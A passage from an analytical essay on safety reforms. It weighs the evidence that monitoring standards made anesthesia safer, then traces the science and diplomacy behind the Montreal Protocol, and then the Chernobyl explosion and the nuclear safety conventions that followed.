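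A carbon dioxide monitor, or *capnograph*, measures the carbon dioxide in the gas a patient breathes out. The lungs supply carbon dioxide steadily and the stomach supplies little or none, so the monitor can show within a few breaths that a tube is in the esophagus. It also detects a disconnected hose almost immediately, whereas the oximeter may read normal for a minute or more while the patient uses up the oxygen left in the lungs. But the oximeter detects when the machine is delivering too little oxygen, while the capnograph can still read normal.

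### Accidents before and after the standards

Eichhorn later counted major accidents in more than a million anesthetics at the Harvard hospitals from 1976 to 1988. He attributed 11 solely to anesthesia and judged eight of them preventable. Only one of the 11 happened after the hospitals adopted the standards.

This could easily be luck. The standards were in force for about a quarter of the period. If they had no effect and the number of patients was steady, the chance that at most one of the 11 accidents would fall in that quarter is

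0.75^11 + (11 × 0.25 × 0.75^10) = 20%

Eichhorn was also counting accidents under rules he had helped write. Hospitals began using oximeters and capnographs in the same years, so even a clear drop in accidents would not have shown how much the rules contributed.

Deaths may also have been falling before 1985. Islam and Auerbach cite a 1985 assessment that put American deaths from general anesthesia at about half the estimate for the 1970s. Both numbers are rough, but if they are comparable, deaths fell substantially before the national standards.

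### The Danish trial

In a Danish trial published in 1993, researchers randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not, both during surgery and in the recovery room. Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often in the patients with oximeters. But the rate of complications after surgery did not differ by a statistically significant amount (10% with oximeters and 9.4% without), and the same number of patients in each group died in the hospital.

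One result did favor the oximeter. Doctors found signs that the heart muscle was short of blood in 12 patients with the device and 26 without it. But the researchers compared many outcomes, so this difference could be due to chance. About 18% of the anesthesiologists said an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event.

Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014), in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, reviewed five trials and found no evidence that oximeters improved outcomes. The review adds little to the Danish result, because the Danish trial supplied about 90% of the patients. The reviewers also noted that all the trials took place in countries with high standards of care, and that oximeters might matter more elsewhere.

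The Danish trial is good evidence that oximeters do not greatly reduce common complications. It was much too small to test their effect on deaths caused by anesthesia. If these occurred in 1 in 10,000 patients, each group of about 10,400 would have had only one. Suppose that oximeters cut the risk in half, from p₁ = 1/10,000 to p₂ = 1/20,000. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level of significance, each group would need about

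7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² = 470,000 patients

The whole trial would have had to be about 45 times as large. APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report on a 1992 meeting, also concludes that testing the most serious outcomes would take many times more patients. Such a trial is now unlikely because few doctors would agree to withhold a standard monitor.

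### The dispute over mortality

The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, reported in 1999 that anesthesia deaths had fallen from 2 in 10,000 anesthetics in the 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 to 300,000. Anesthesiologists often repeat this claim, as in the ASA article *Patient Safety It's in Our Heritage*. The Becker's ASC article *Dr. Ellison Pierce, "Father of Modern Anesthesia-Safety Movement," Dies at 82* describes a faster drop, crediting Pierce's campaign for monitors with reducing deaths from 1 in 10,000 anesthetics to 1 in 200,000 in under two years.

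In 2002 Robert Lagasse, an anesthesiologist in New York, challenged the Institute's claim. He reviewed 23 published estimates and found that the rate depended heavily on which deaths the researchers counted. His own data, from 184,472 anesthetics at two hospital networks between 1992 and 1999, show how much this matters:

| Deaths counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| All deaths during or within two days of a procedure | 1 in 532 |
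| Deaths to which an error by anesthesia staff contributed | 1 in 13,000 |
| Deaths to which such an error was a major contributor | 1 in 46,000 |
| Deaths involving an anesthesia error that led to legal action | 1 in 61,000 |
| The same, among relatively healthy patients only | 1 in 127,000 |

Only one study in Lagasse's review had a death rate as low as 1 in 200,000. It counted only deaths during surgery that were due solely to anesthesia, and only among relatively healthy patients. Its figure of 1 in 200,200 appears to come from Eichhorn's count at Harvard. Comparing that figure with older estimates that included sicker patients and more kinds of death makes the improvement look much larger than it was.

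The stable death rate that Lagasse reported could hide better care, because surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients. The trial also doesn't rule out a fall in deaths, because a benefit too small to detect among 20,802 patients can still save many lives across millions of operations. Anesthesiologists also got safer drugs, better training and better machines during the same years. Each of these may have helped a little, and no study of a single device would measure their combined effect. Anesthesia probably became much safer, and monitoring probably contributed, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

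Better records can make anesthesia look less safe. Australia's reported rate of anesthesia deaths rose from 1 in 79,509 in 1997–1999 to 1 in 56,000 in 2000–2002. *Safety in Anaesthesia*, published by Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management, attributes the rise to a more accurate count of anesthetics.

By the late 2010s, estimates for industrialized countries were about 7 to 8 anesthesia-related deaths per million. Definitions differ, so comparing these figures with Lagasse's cannot show how much safer anesthesia has become since the 1990s. Between 0.4% and 0.6% of surgical patients died during or after their operations, so anesthesia accounted for at most about 1 in 500 of those deaths.

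## The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Governments acted to protect the ozone layer when most of the harm was still a prediction, whereas anesthesiologists reformed their practice after thousands of patients had died.

The ozone layer, roughly 10 to 25 miles up in the stratosphere, absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. When it thins, more of that light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station was thinning sharply every spring. Newspapers called the thinned region the ozone hole. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Few people live under the ozone hole, so the chemicals did far less harm there than they could have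 done elsewhere.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, which made them useful. They also react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere, so they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. There, stronger ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms, and each atom can start this cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a single oxygen atom, which sunlight has split from another molecule, and releases the chlorine, which can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound.

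Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted in *Nature* in June 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. They reasoned from laboratory chemistry, since nobody had yet measured any damage. They calculated that CFCs would remain in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, so ozone loss would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

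The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual global ozone loss at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. The danger therefore seemed to be shrinking just before the hole became known.

### Spray cans and the Vienna Convention

American agencies banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden also restricted them. The American ban was cheap because manufacturers could use other propellants or simple pumps, and many customers had already switched. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the early 1980s world production was rising again.

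International talks began in 1982 under the United Nations Environment Programme. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans, which most of them had already adopted. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its producers little because they had capacity to spare. Neither side would accept the other's plan.

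In the Vienna Convention of March 22, 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and monitoring and to share information, but they set no limits on any chemical. They also passed a resolution to resume talks on binding limits, aiming to reach an agreement in 1987.

### The record from Halley

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey sent their results to *Nature* in December 1984, which published them on May 16, 1985. The Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the late 1950s with a Dobson spectrophotometer. This instrument measures how much ozone lies overhead by comparing two wavelengths of ultraviolet light, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly.

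Average October ozone at Halley had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984, a loss of roughly a third. One hundred units equal a layer of pure ozone 1 millimeter thick at ground-level pressure (NOAA, 2026). Farman at first suspected the aging instrument, but a replacement gave similarly low readings. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had also reported low ozone at another Antarctic station in 1984, but with only about a year of data he could not show a trend.

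NASA had a satellite measuring ozone over all of Antarctica. Its software flagged readings below 180 units as possible errors but kept them, contrary to a popular story that it threw them away. In 1984, while checking data from the previous October, NASA scientists noticed a cluster of flags over the continent. They compared the readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which showed normal ozone but later proved wrong. The NASA team was still preparing to present its findings when the British paper appeared. NASA's archived data then showed that the loss covered an area larger than the United States.

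The delay was understandable because no model had predicted a loss this large, and a faulty instrument was a reasonable first guess. The British team's long record from one place made a steady decline harder to dismiss.

### How scientists linked the hole to chlorine

Farman and his colleagues blamed CFCs but could not correctly explain how CFCs caused the hole. The cycle that Molina and Rowland described needs single oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the weak sunlight of the early Antarctic spring. Some scientists proposed that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, and others that solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone.

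In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues suggested that the missing ingredient was cloud. In winter a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps extremely cold air over Antarctica, and thin clouds form in it. Reactions on the cloud particles free chlorine from its stable compounds. When the sun returns, a different cycle begins:

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

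This cycle needs no free oxygen atoms. Its speed depends on how often two chlorine monoxide molecules collide, so doubling the concentration of chlorine monoxide makes the cycle run about four times as fast. That helps explain why a gradual rise in CFCs could produce such a steep loss of ozone.

In 1986, an expedition to Antarctica took measurements from the ground and found unusual amounts of active chlorine. The decisive measurements came from aircraft flying out of Punta Arenas, Chile, between mid-August and late September 1987. On August 23, an instrument built by James Anderson of Harvard recorded very high chlorine monoxide inside the polar vortex, while ozone was still fairly normal. By September 16, ozone in the same region had collapsed, and it fell almost exactly where chlorine monoxide rose. The order of events made chlorine a much more convincing cause than winds. The flights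 also measured too little nitrogen oxide to support the theory that solar activity had caused the loss.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol the same day, September 16. NASA announced the first results two weeks later, so although the negotiators knew about the hole, they did not have the evidence that tied it to CFCs.

### What produced the treaty

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives most of the credit to earlier science and to diplomacy. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), he recalls that delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it, and relied instead on models of gradual global ozone loss. The timetable fits this account, since the Vienna resolution had scheduled the talks before the British paper appeared. But Benedick was describing a success of his own profession, and delegates could still have had the hole in mind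 even if they didn't discuss it. His account also has to explain why governments deadlocked in 1985 could agree in 1987.

The American government had also become much more ambitious about restricting CFCs. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to regulate them, and the settlement required the agency to decide in 1987 whether to act. If the United States was going to restrict CFCs anyway, American companies preferred a treaty that also bound their foreign competitors.

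The government's economic estimates also favored strong limits. The EPA's analysis, published in 1988, put the long-term benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion and the costs at $21 billion:

3,600 / 21 = about 170

Even if the United States had acted alone, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the costs. Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer deaths. These numbers help explain why President Reagan, who generally opposed regulation, approved a strong negotiating position, but not why European governments compromised. They also depended on forecasts of CFC use and ozone loss many decades ahead. The National Academy's estimates of ozone loss had fallen by three-quarters or more in the five years to 1984, so officials had some reason to distrust such forecasts.

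A more cynical explanation is that regulation suited DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. When the company dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, European producers suspected that the Americans had substitutes ready. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article that DuPont stood to gain from regulation because it could sell more expensive substitutes that smaller rivals would struggle to develop.

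Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) casts doubt on the stronger version of this claim. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and had to restart it in 1986. Parson gives more weight to an international scientific assessment published that year, which made it much harder for industry to argue that the science was too uncertain to justify any limits. DuPont's later behavior supports his view. The company had endorsed limits on the growth of CFCs, but as late as early March 1988 its chairman rejected a call to stop making them. On March 15 a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was falling over the Northern Hemisphere too and that chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Commercial interest explains why DuPont gave way, but not why it kept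 resisting a phaseout until the evidence changed.

The ozone hole probably increased the pressure on governments in 1986 and 1987, although nobody can measure by how much. Talks on limits would have taken place without it. Its effect is much clearer after the treaty was signed, when the aircraft results helped turn a partial cut into a complete phaseout.

### How the treaty works

The original Protocol froze the use of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then required cuts of 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Developing countries that used little had ten more years to comply. The limits cover both production and *consumption*, which the treaty defines as

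production + imports − exports

so a country cannot meet its target by buying CFCs abroad. The treaty also weights each chemical by how much ozone a ton of it destroys compared with a ton of CFC-11. A ton of the solvent CFC-113, for example, counts as 0.8 tons. Governments could therefore cut first wherever substitutes were cheapest, as long as the weighted total fell.

A 50% cut was too small to stop CFCs from accumulating. In the late 1980s the atmosphere contained roughly 8 million tons of CFC-12, one of the most common types, and sunlight destroyed about 1% of it a year, or 80,000 tons. Emissions were about 400,000 tons a year. Halving them would have left

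200,000 − 80,000 = 120,000 tons

of additional CFC-12 in the atmosphere every year. Stopping the increase at once would have required a cut of about 80%.

The negotiators designed the treaty so that members could tighten controls on chemicals it already covered at regular meetings, without ratifying anything new. Members try to reach consensus, but under the current rules a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. In practice they have made these changes by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have made it harder to hold out. A change normally binds every member six months after official notice, whereas under the tacit acceptance procedure for ships, enough objections can block a change. In London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they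 moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

Adding a new group of chemicals to the protocol requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the treaty's administrative office, states that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

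Trade limits gave countries a reason to join. Members may not trade CFCs with non-members or import from them certain products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these limits gave countries more reason to join as membership grew, because a country that stayed out lost more of its customers. The Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, which ensured a large market among members from the start. Barrett's argument explains why almost every country joined and few cheated, but it explains less about why the first group wanted a treaty.

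China and India initially stayed out of the protocol. They used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators, and they objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals in developing countries. Members offered $160 million for the first three years, and up to $240 million if China and India joined. Both did by 1992. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that the treaty is one of the few to be universally ratified.

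The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is 41% to 57% of the estimate and well below the record $965 million that KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives for the previous three years. The Secretariat nonetheless calls the support adequate. Since most of the remaining work concerns HFCs, a shortfall would probably slow progress on climate more than the recovery of the ozone layer.

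Engineers from companies that used CFCs joined the technical panels, which estimate costs and also work out which uses can end and how soon. Parson considers this one of the main reasons the limits tightened so quickly, because companies kept finding substitutes faster than they had expected. Electronics manufacturers, for instance, learned to clean circuit boards with water-based products, or to solder them in ways that needed no cleaning. The panels still do this work, and in July 2026 they advised governments on subjects including a fire-suppressing gas that airlines still use, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

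### What happened to the ozone layer

Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Secretariat's count, despite illegal emissions of CFC-11 that scientists reported in 2018. The atmosphere responds much more slowly. If a chemical has an average lifetime of τ years and all emissions stop, the fraction left after t years is

e^(−t/τ)

CFC-12 has a lifetime of about 100 years, so 78% of a given amount would remain after 25 years. The WMO reports that since about 2000, the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen roughly a third of the way back to what it was before the hole.

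The size of the ozone hole in any one year is poor evidence of recovery, because the weather strongly affects it. Steinbrecht (2026) notes that the slow decline in ozone-depleting chemicals has had relatively little influence on year-to-year variation. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because the polar vortex was unusually strong. NOAA quotes an estimate by Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. It averaged 9.6 million square miles, so the improvement is real but still modest.

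In 2025 Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues published a more careful test in *Nature*. They used climate models to simulate how a fall in ozone-depleting chemicals should change Antarctic ozone at each altitude and in each month, then looked for that pattern in satellite data and compared it with the patterns that natural variation produces in the models. By 2018 the match was strong enough for them to conclude with 95% confidence that the recovery came mainly from the decline in these chemicals. This is unusually good evidence for an environmental reform, because a change in the weather would be unlikely to produce the whole pattern. The evidence that the treaty caused the decline comes from the production records, not from this study.

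The largest estimates of the treaty's benefit come from simulations of a world without it. Newman and colleagues (2009) modeled what would have happened if governments had never regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production had grown by 3% a year. By 2065 the world would have lost 67% of the ozone it had in 1980. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn would have more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes, where much of the world's population lives.

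That simulation is a good guide to what the chemicals could do, but it exaggerates what the Protocol prevented, because it also removes earlier measures such as the spray can ban and assumes that nobody would have reacted as the damage grew. The aircraft flights would have implicated chlorine in 1987 even without a treaty, and some governments would surely have acted soon afterward. Estimates of lives saved have the same problem. The EPA calculates that the treaty and its later amendments will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100, but this is also a comparison with a world that never limited the chemicals.

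Full recovery is still decades away. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continued. Scientists have since completed the executive summary of the next edition, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Recent news reports suggest that the Antarctic recovery may come later than expected. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) quoted a government projection of the late 2060s, whereas The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives the 2070s. The two dates may rest on different methods, so the difference may not indicate a delay.

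One known source of delay is an exemption in the treaty. Companies may still make ozone-depleting chemicals as *feedstocks*, the raw materials for other products, because governments assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that about 3.6% typically escapes and that production has grown. They estimate that if emissions continue at that rate, the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes could be delayed by 6 to 11 years.

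## Chernobyl and the international nuclear safety conventions

In 1986, governments agreed on two treaties within five months of the explosion at Chernobyl, a nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. This was faster than their response to the ozone hole, when they adopted the Montreal Protocol a little over two years after British scientists reported it. The Chernobyl treaties covered warning other countries about an accident and helping afterward. Governments did not agree on a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994.

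### Why the reactor exploded

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design. In most power reactors, water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, which sustains the chain reaction, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, and the cooling water absorbs some of them. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so if more of the water boiled, the power could rise and produce still more steam.

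Operators controlled the reactor with rods that absorb neutrons. The steam effect grew much stronger when few rods were in the core, so the rules required the equivalent of at least 15. The operators thought this rule existed only to keep the power evenly distributed, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The equipment that calculated this equivalent was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

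On the night of April 25–26, 1986, the staff of reactor 4 were testing whether a turbine could keep cooling pumps running as it slowed down after a power failure. The reactor had run at half power for about 11 hours, and then its output fell almost to zero. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the fuel. The operators withdrew nearly all the control rods to raise the power, but reached only 200 megawatts of heat instead of the 700 the test plan required. They changed the plan and went ahead at the lower power.

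As the turbine slowed, four of the eight pumps slowed too, and more water boiled. At 1:23:40 a.m. an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Each control rod had a length of graphite below it, which kept water out of the space the rod left when operators withdrew it. But with the rod fully raised, 1.25 meters of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the power at the bottom of the core went up. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. According to a timeline from Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, power surge alarms came on after three seconds.

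The structure around the core could withstand the steam from two burst fuel channels. When more than two burst at once, the steam lifted the 2,000-tonne cover and tore open the remaining channels.

Nobody knows for certain whether the slowing pumps or the rods started the surge. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably decisive, but argued that the answer hardly mattered because the design had several weaknesses, any of which could have caused such an accident.

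### From operator error to design and secrecy

Soviet engineers had seen signs of both main faults. In 1975 an accident damaged fuel at the Leningrad plant, the first with RBMK reactors, and showed in retrospect how a local rise in power could feed on itself. It was only a partial precursor, because engineers did not identify the fault in the rods until 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer then told the other RBMK plants that he would change the design and limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but he did neither. The staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident, just as the operators at Three Mile Island had not learned from Davis-Besse.

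At an international meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists attributed the accident to an extremely unlikely series of violations by the operators. They admitted that the steam effect, a design flaw, had played a part, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, but they did not mention the rods. The IAEA's advisers, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), found the Soviet explanation plausible and relied on it in their first report, INSAG-1.

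A Soviet commission reported in 1991 that by early June 1986, more than two months before the Vienna meeting, officials had received documents describing defects in the reactor's design. INSAG revised its view in its 1992 report, INSAG-7, which found that some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, no rule had prohibited running the reactor for long periods below 700 megawatts, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling. INSAG still condemned the operators for improvising a new test with the reactor in an unfamiliar state. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, disputed the revised report too, arguing in Nuclear Engineering International that its account of the cooling water was wrong, though he had an obvious interest in the question.

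The change matters for judging the reforms because the remedy for bad operators is training and discipline, whereas a faulty shutdown system needs rebuilding at every plant that has one.

### A cloud without a warning

On April 28, two days after the explosion, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected unusually high radiation. Moscow acknowledged the accident only after the Swedes asked for an explanation. Until then, other governments could not advise people to stay indoors or keep cows off contaminated grass, because they did not know a radioactive cloud was coming.

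No general treaty required the Soviet Union to warn other countries about the accident. Expert groups at the IAEA had drawn up voluntary guidelines in 1983 and 1984 on helping after an accident and on exchanging information about radioactive releases that cross borders. The guidelines included points of contact for the first message.

### Two treaties in five months

According to the IAEA, its director general, Hans Blix, was in Moscow by May 9, when the Soviet government promised to share information about the accident. On May 21 the agency's governing board called for experts to draft both agreements. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, met in Vienna from July 21 to August 15 and approved the texts by consensus. A special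 session of the agency's members adopted them and opened them for signature on September 26.

The negotiators also required the consent of only three countries for the notification convention to enter into force, which it did on October 27, 1986, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The assistance convention followed in February 1987. Governments could apply either treaty provisionally before it bound them.

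The newsletter The Option Space argues that without the IAEA the treaties would probably have taken years. The Soviet Union was already a member, so it did not have to accept an invitation from a rival. The agency employed nuclear engineers and treaty lawyers, and its earlier guidelines gave the drafters something to work from. The newsletter compares the drafting with the nine years governments spent negotiating the Convention on the Law of the Sea. That comparison exaggerates the agency's contribution, because the law of the sea covers fishing, shipping and mining across most of the planet, while the notification treaty has one central duty. But drafting the treaties in three and a half weeks would have been very hard without a place to meet and a text to start from.

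The other reason for the speed is that the treaties required little. Under the first, the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), a country must notify others "forthwith" of an accident that has sent, or may send, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no radiation threshold, so the country that had the accident makes the first judgment about whether it has to report. The list of facilities covers all reactors, including military ones, but omits nuclear weapons. Countries *may* report other accidents, and the five recognized nuclear powers said they would do so for weapons. The convention provides no penalty for failing to report, and a country can opt out of binding arbitration and of the International Court of Justice when it joins.

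The assistance convention leaves even more to each country's discretion. A country that receives a request for help must promptly decide and say whether it can help, but it does not have to do so.

### Have countries given warning?

Few accidents since 1986 have tested the duty to notify. Japan informed the IAEA about the emergency at Fukushima on March 11, 2011, the day the tsunami struck, but people around the world were already watching the disaster, so silence would have been pointless.

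A harder test came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, but no government reported an accident. In 2019 Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in the journal *PNAS* that the material had most likely come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, which Russia denied. Once again, other countries learned of a release from their own instruments. But the amounts outside Russia were too small to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if Mayak was the source.

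These cases are too few to establish how well countries comply. Countries have widely adopted the convention, and it created contact points that must be available at all hours. Better monitoring may have done as much as the convention to discourage secrecy, because a government now knows that its neighbors will probably detect a large release anyway.

### Refitting the RBMK

The most direct reform was to the remaining RBMK reactors, because a notification treaty cannot prevent an explosion. Soviet engineers began modifying the reactors soon after the accident. They replaced the control rods with a design that left no column of water at the bottom, cut the insertion time from 18 seconds to 12 and added 24 fast emergency rods. They also installed up to 90 fixed absorbers in each core and used more highly enriched fuel, which together weakened the tendency of steam to increase the reactor's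 power.

The size of the change is easiest to see in units of β, the small share of neutrons that appear a little after an atom splits. These late neutrons keep a reactor slow enough to control. If a disturbance strengthens the chain reaction by more than β, the reaction can grow without waiting for them, and the power multiplies in a fraction of a second. In the old RBMK, the calculated effect of losing all the cooling water during routine operation was

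+4β to +5β

The new emergency rods could add more than 2β of negative reactivity in under 2.5 seconds. Their designers said this would offset the effect of a complete loss of water, which implies that the other changes had at least halved the steam effect.

INSAG got these figures from the Soviet side and had not verified them. It also warned that keeping the richer fuel in the reactor for longer would undo part of the benefit. Ukraine closed the last reactor at Chernobyl in 2000, and Lithuania closed Ignalina by the end of 2009 as a condition of joining the European Union. Russia was still running seven RBMKs in 2025. No RBMK has exploded since 1986, but that is weak evidence by itself. A better reason to credit the refit is that it removed a known cause of the accident.

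### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

In May 1989 nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They modeled it on INPO, the American industry's inspection body, and adopted INPO's practice of visits by experts from other companies. These visits gave Soviet operators regular contact with foreign engineers, which their predecessors at Chernobyl had lacked.

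According to NucNet (2009), a nuclear industry news agency, the IAEA had offered its own safety reviews since 1982, and the Three Mile Island accident had sped up the plans for them. The review teams can come only if a government invites them. WANO has the advantage that its members are the companies that run the plants. INPO could rely on the threat of action by the NRC, but WANO has no international regulator behind it. Like INPO, WANO keeps its findings confidential. Membership in WANO did not prevent the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, whose owner was a member.

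### A treaty based on peer review

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it came into force in 1996. Its preamble, in Euratom's *Convention on nuclear safety* (1999), reaffirms that the country with jurisdiction over a plant is responsible for its safety. The convention sets general duties, such as having a regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. If a plant cannot be made safe enough, the government must plan to close it, but it may consider energy supplies and economic effects when deciding how soon.

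Members rely on embarrassment to enforce the rules. Every three years or so, each country writes a report on how it meets its duties. Other members read the report, send questions and discuss the answers with the country's officials at a meeting in Vienna. The members then adopt a joint summary by consensus. They cannot fine a country, inspect its plants or order it to shut one.

The convention had 98 members in April 2026, according to the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), and 87 of them took part in that month's meeting, according to the French regulator ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). This high participation does not show that the reviews make plants safer, and governments have little reason to be harsh with colleagues who will soon review them. Lithuania's regulator, VATESI, reported in *Lithuania’s success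 in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that everyone present agreed the country was meeting its obligations.

The process also assumes that a government controls its own plants. Britain told the 2026 meeting that Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant was preventing Ukraine's regulator from doing its job.

### The test of Fukushima

Japan had gone through four of these reviews, in 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2008, before three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. More than 160,000 people fled nearby towns. Throughout those years, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, despite the duty to keep regulation and promotion effectively separate. Japan created an independent regulator only in 2012. The reviews may have helped in less visible ways, but they did not correct this obvious weakness.

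The international response to Fukushima was milder than the response to Chernobyl in 1986. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, proposed in June 2011 that international experts should check randomly selected plants. The non-binding action plan that governments endorsed in September only encouraged them to invite such visits. But most countries with reactors reassessed how their plants would cope with extreme events, and WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews.

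In December 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The amendment, reproduced in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), would have required countries to design and build plants to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination, and to apply the same objective when deciding on improvements to existing plants. Improving older plants would have been the expensive part. The United States, which had the most reactors, and Russia, which exported the most, resisted the proposal, according to eight unnamed diplomats in a report carried by Swissinfo.

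At a conference in Vienna on February 9, 2015, the members dropped the amendment and adopted a declaration by consensus. The declaration kept the Swiss objective for new plants, called for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements at existing ones, and asked countries to cover the subject in their next reports. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, as saying that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". But in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a statement from his own agency, ENSI, he called the result a success.

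### Would a stricter treaty have worked?

Defenders of the convention reply that governments would not have joined a stricter one. Opponents of the amendment also argued that it would get stuck in national parliaments, according to The Japan Times (2015). Under the convention's rules, an amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the members ratify it. With 77 members, that meant

0.75 × 77 = 57.75

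or 58 ratifications, and even then it would have bound only the countries that had ratified. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the conference and later became head of the IAEA, warned that a "two tiered" system would be a clear loss. Governments had met a similar problem with the 1960 convention on safety at sea, whose amendments never gained enough acceptances.

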